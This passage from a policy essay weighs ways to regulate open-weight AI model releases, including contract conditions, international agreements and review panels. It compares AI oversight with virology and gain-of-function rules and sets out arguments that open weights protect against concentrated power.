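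The government could also buy AI services only from companies that submit all their open models for review, much as the 2026 pathogen policy makes universities that take federal money report some privately funded work. A contract condition would be quicker to adopt than a licensing statute, but it would not affect a company that never sells to the government. Officials could also use the threat of lost contracts to punish a company for unrelated reasons.

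### Could governments agree on releases?

Only an international agreement would deal directly with foreign releases. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), political consultant Joe Borelli urges President Trump to explore an agreement with China on the pace of AI development, as Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. Borelli also wants companies to report AI incidents and federal checks to cover models they use only internally.

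China may have its own reasons to limit some releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Chinese rules on generative AI and Xi Jinping's July speech both stress development and security. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. A government worried about control could accept a ban on publishing models that help people make pandemic viruses while still promoting most open models.

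A ban on releasing model weights would be easier to monitor than a ban on secret training, because anyone can download a published model and test it. But inspectors would discover a breach only after the weights were public. Every country with a capable developer would also have to join, because a single holdout could supply the rest of the world.

### Is virology already better regulated than AI?

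Angela Rasmussen, the virologist who called HHS's review a "black box" in 2022, argues that AI companies are in no position to lecture her field. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells recent AI incidents as if they had happened in virology laboratories. One laboratory's virus infects a competitor, and another boasts of a virus so dangerous that only a few powerful organizations may know about it. An imagined member of the public asks for an investigation, then for stricter regulation, and finally for someone outside the industry to take charge.

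Her strongest point is that virologists and AI companies are held to unequal standards. Virologists answer to their institutions and to local and federal authorities, and sometimes must follow international rules. No federal law imposes similar supervision on American companies that train models, even after incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. On this view, AI regulators should first copy the ordinary safety rules that virologists already follow, and leave the disputed reviews of a few unusual experiments for later.

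Rasmussen is right about the difference, but she overstates how complete the rules on virology are. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, notes that the main American biosafety manual is only advisory and that oversight differs among universities, companies and government laboratories. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, dangerous gain-of-function work also remains legal if it receives no federal money, and officials know little about what private laboratories do. Rasmussen writes that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", but critics of the two bird flu projects thought HHS had allowed such risks.

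Her comparison is most useful while a company still holds its weights and can lose control of them. It is less useful for deliberate releases, because American virologists also face few legal limits on what they publish.

### Do open weights protect people from concentrated power?

Advocates of open weights object that a review panel would create its own danger, because whoever controls the best models, or decides who may have them, gains power over everyone else. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, calls open models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, and accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop a change that would empower the public.

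Users of a hosted model depend on the company that runs it. That company may be able to read a dissident's questions, and a government can order it to cut the dissident off, much as the June directive cut off Anthropic's customers. Nobody can do that to someone who has the weights and a computer that can run them. A hostile government could also take over a licensing panel, then approve its allies' models and delay the rest.

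Open models also let people defend themselves without first persuading a company that they deserve access. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. It responds to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who argues that open weights discourage investment in leading models and could leave the state to provide AI as a public service. The essay replies that free models pose little threat if customers still think the best closed models are worth paying for, and that customers switching to free models is ordinary competition.

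These are good reasons to let people download most models, but they don't show that every model should be open. An authoritarian government can download the same weights and use them for surveillance. Activists mostly need a capable model that nobody can switch off, and existing open models may already be good enough for much of their work. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

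The 2025 suspension in pathogen oversight also halted tuberculosis research, which supports the advocates' fear that a narrow power would grow. Congress could guard against this by letting the panel refuse a model only for listed dangers, such as help with making a pandemic virus. It could also make each refusal expire after six months unless the panel justified it again with current tests. To renew a refusal, the panel would have to show that the model was still more dangerous than what people could already download.
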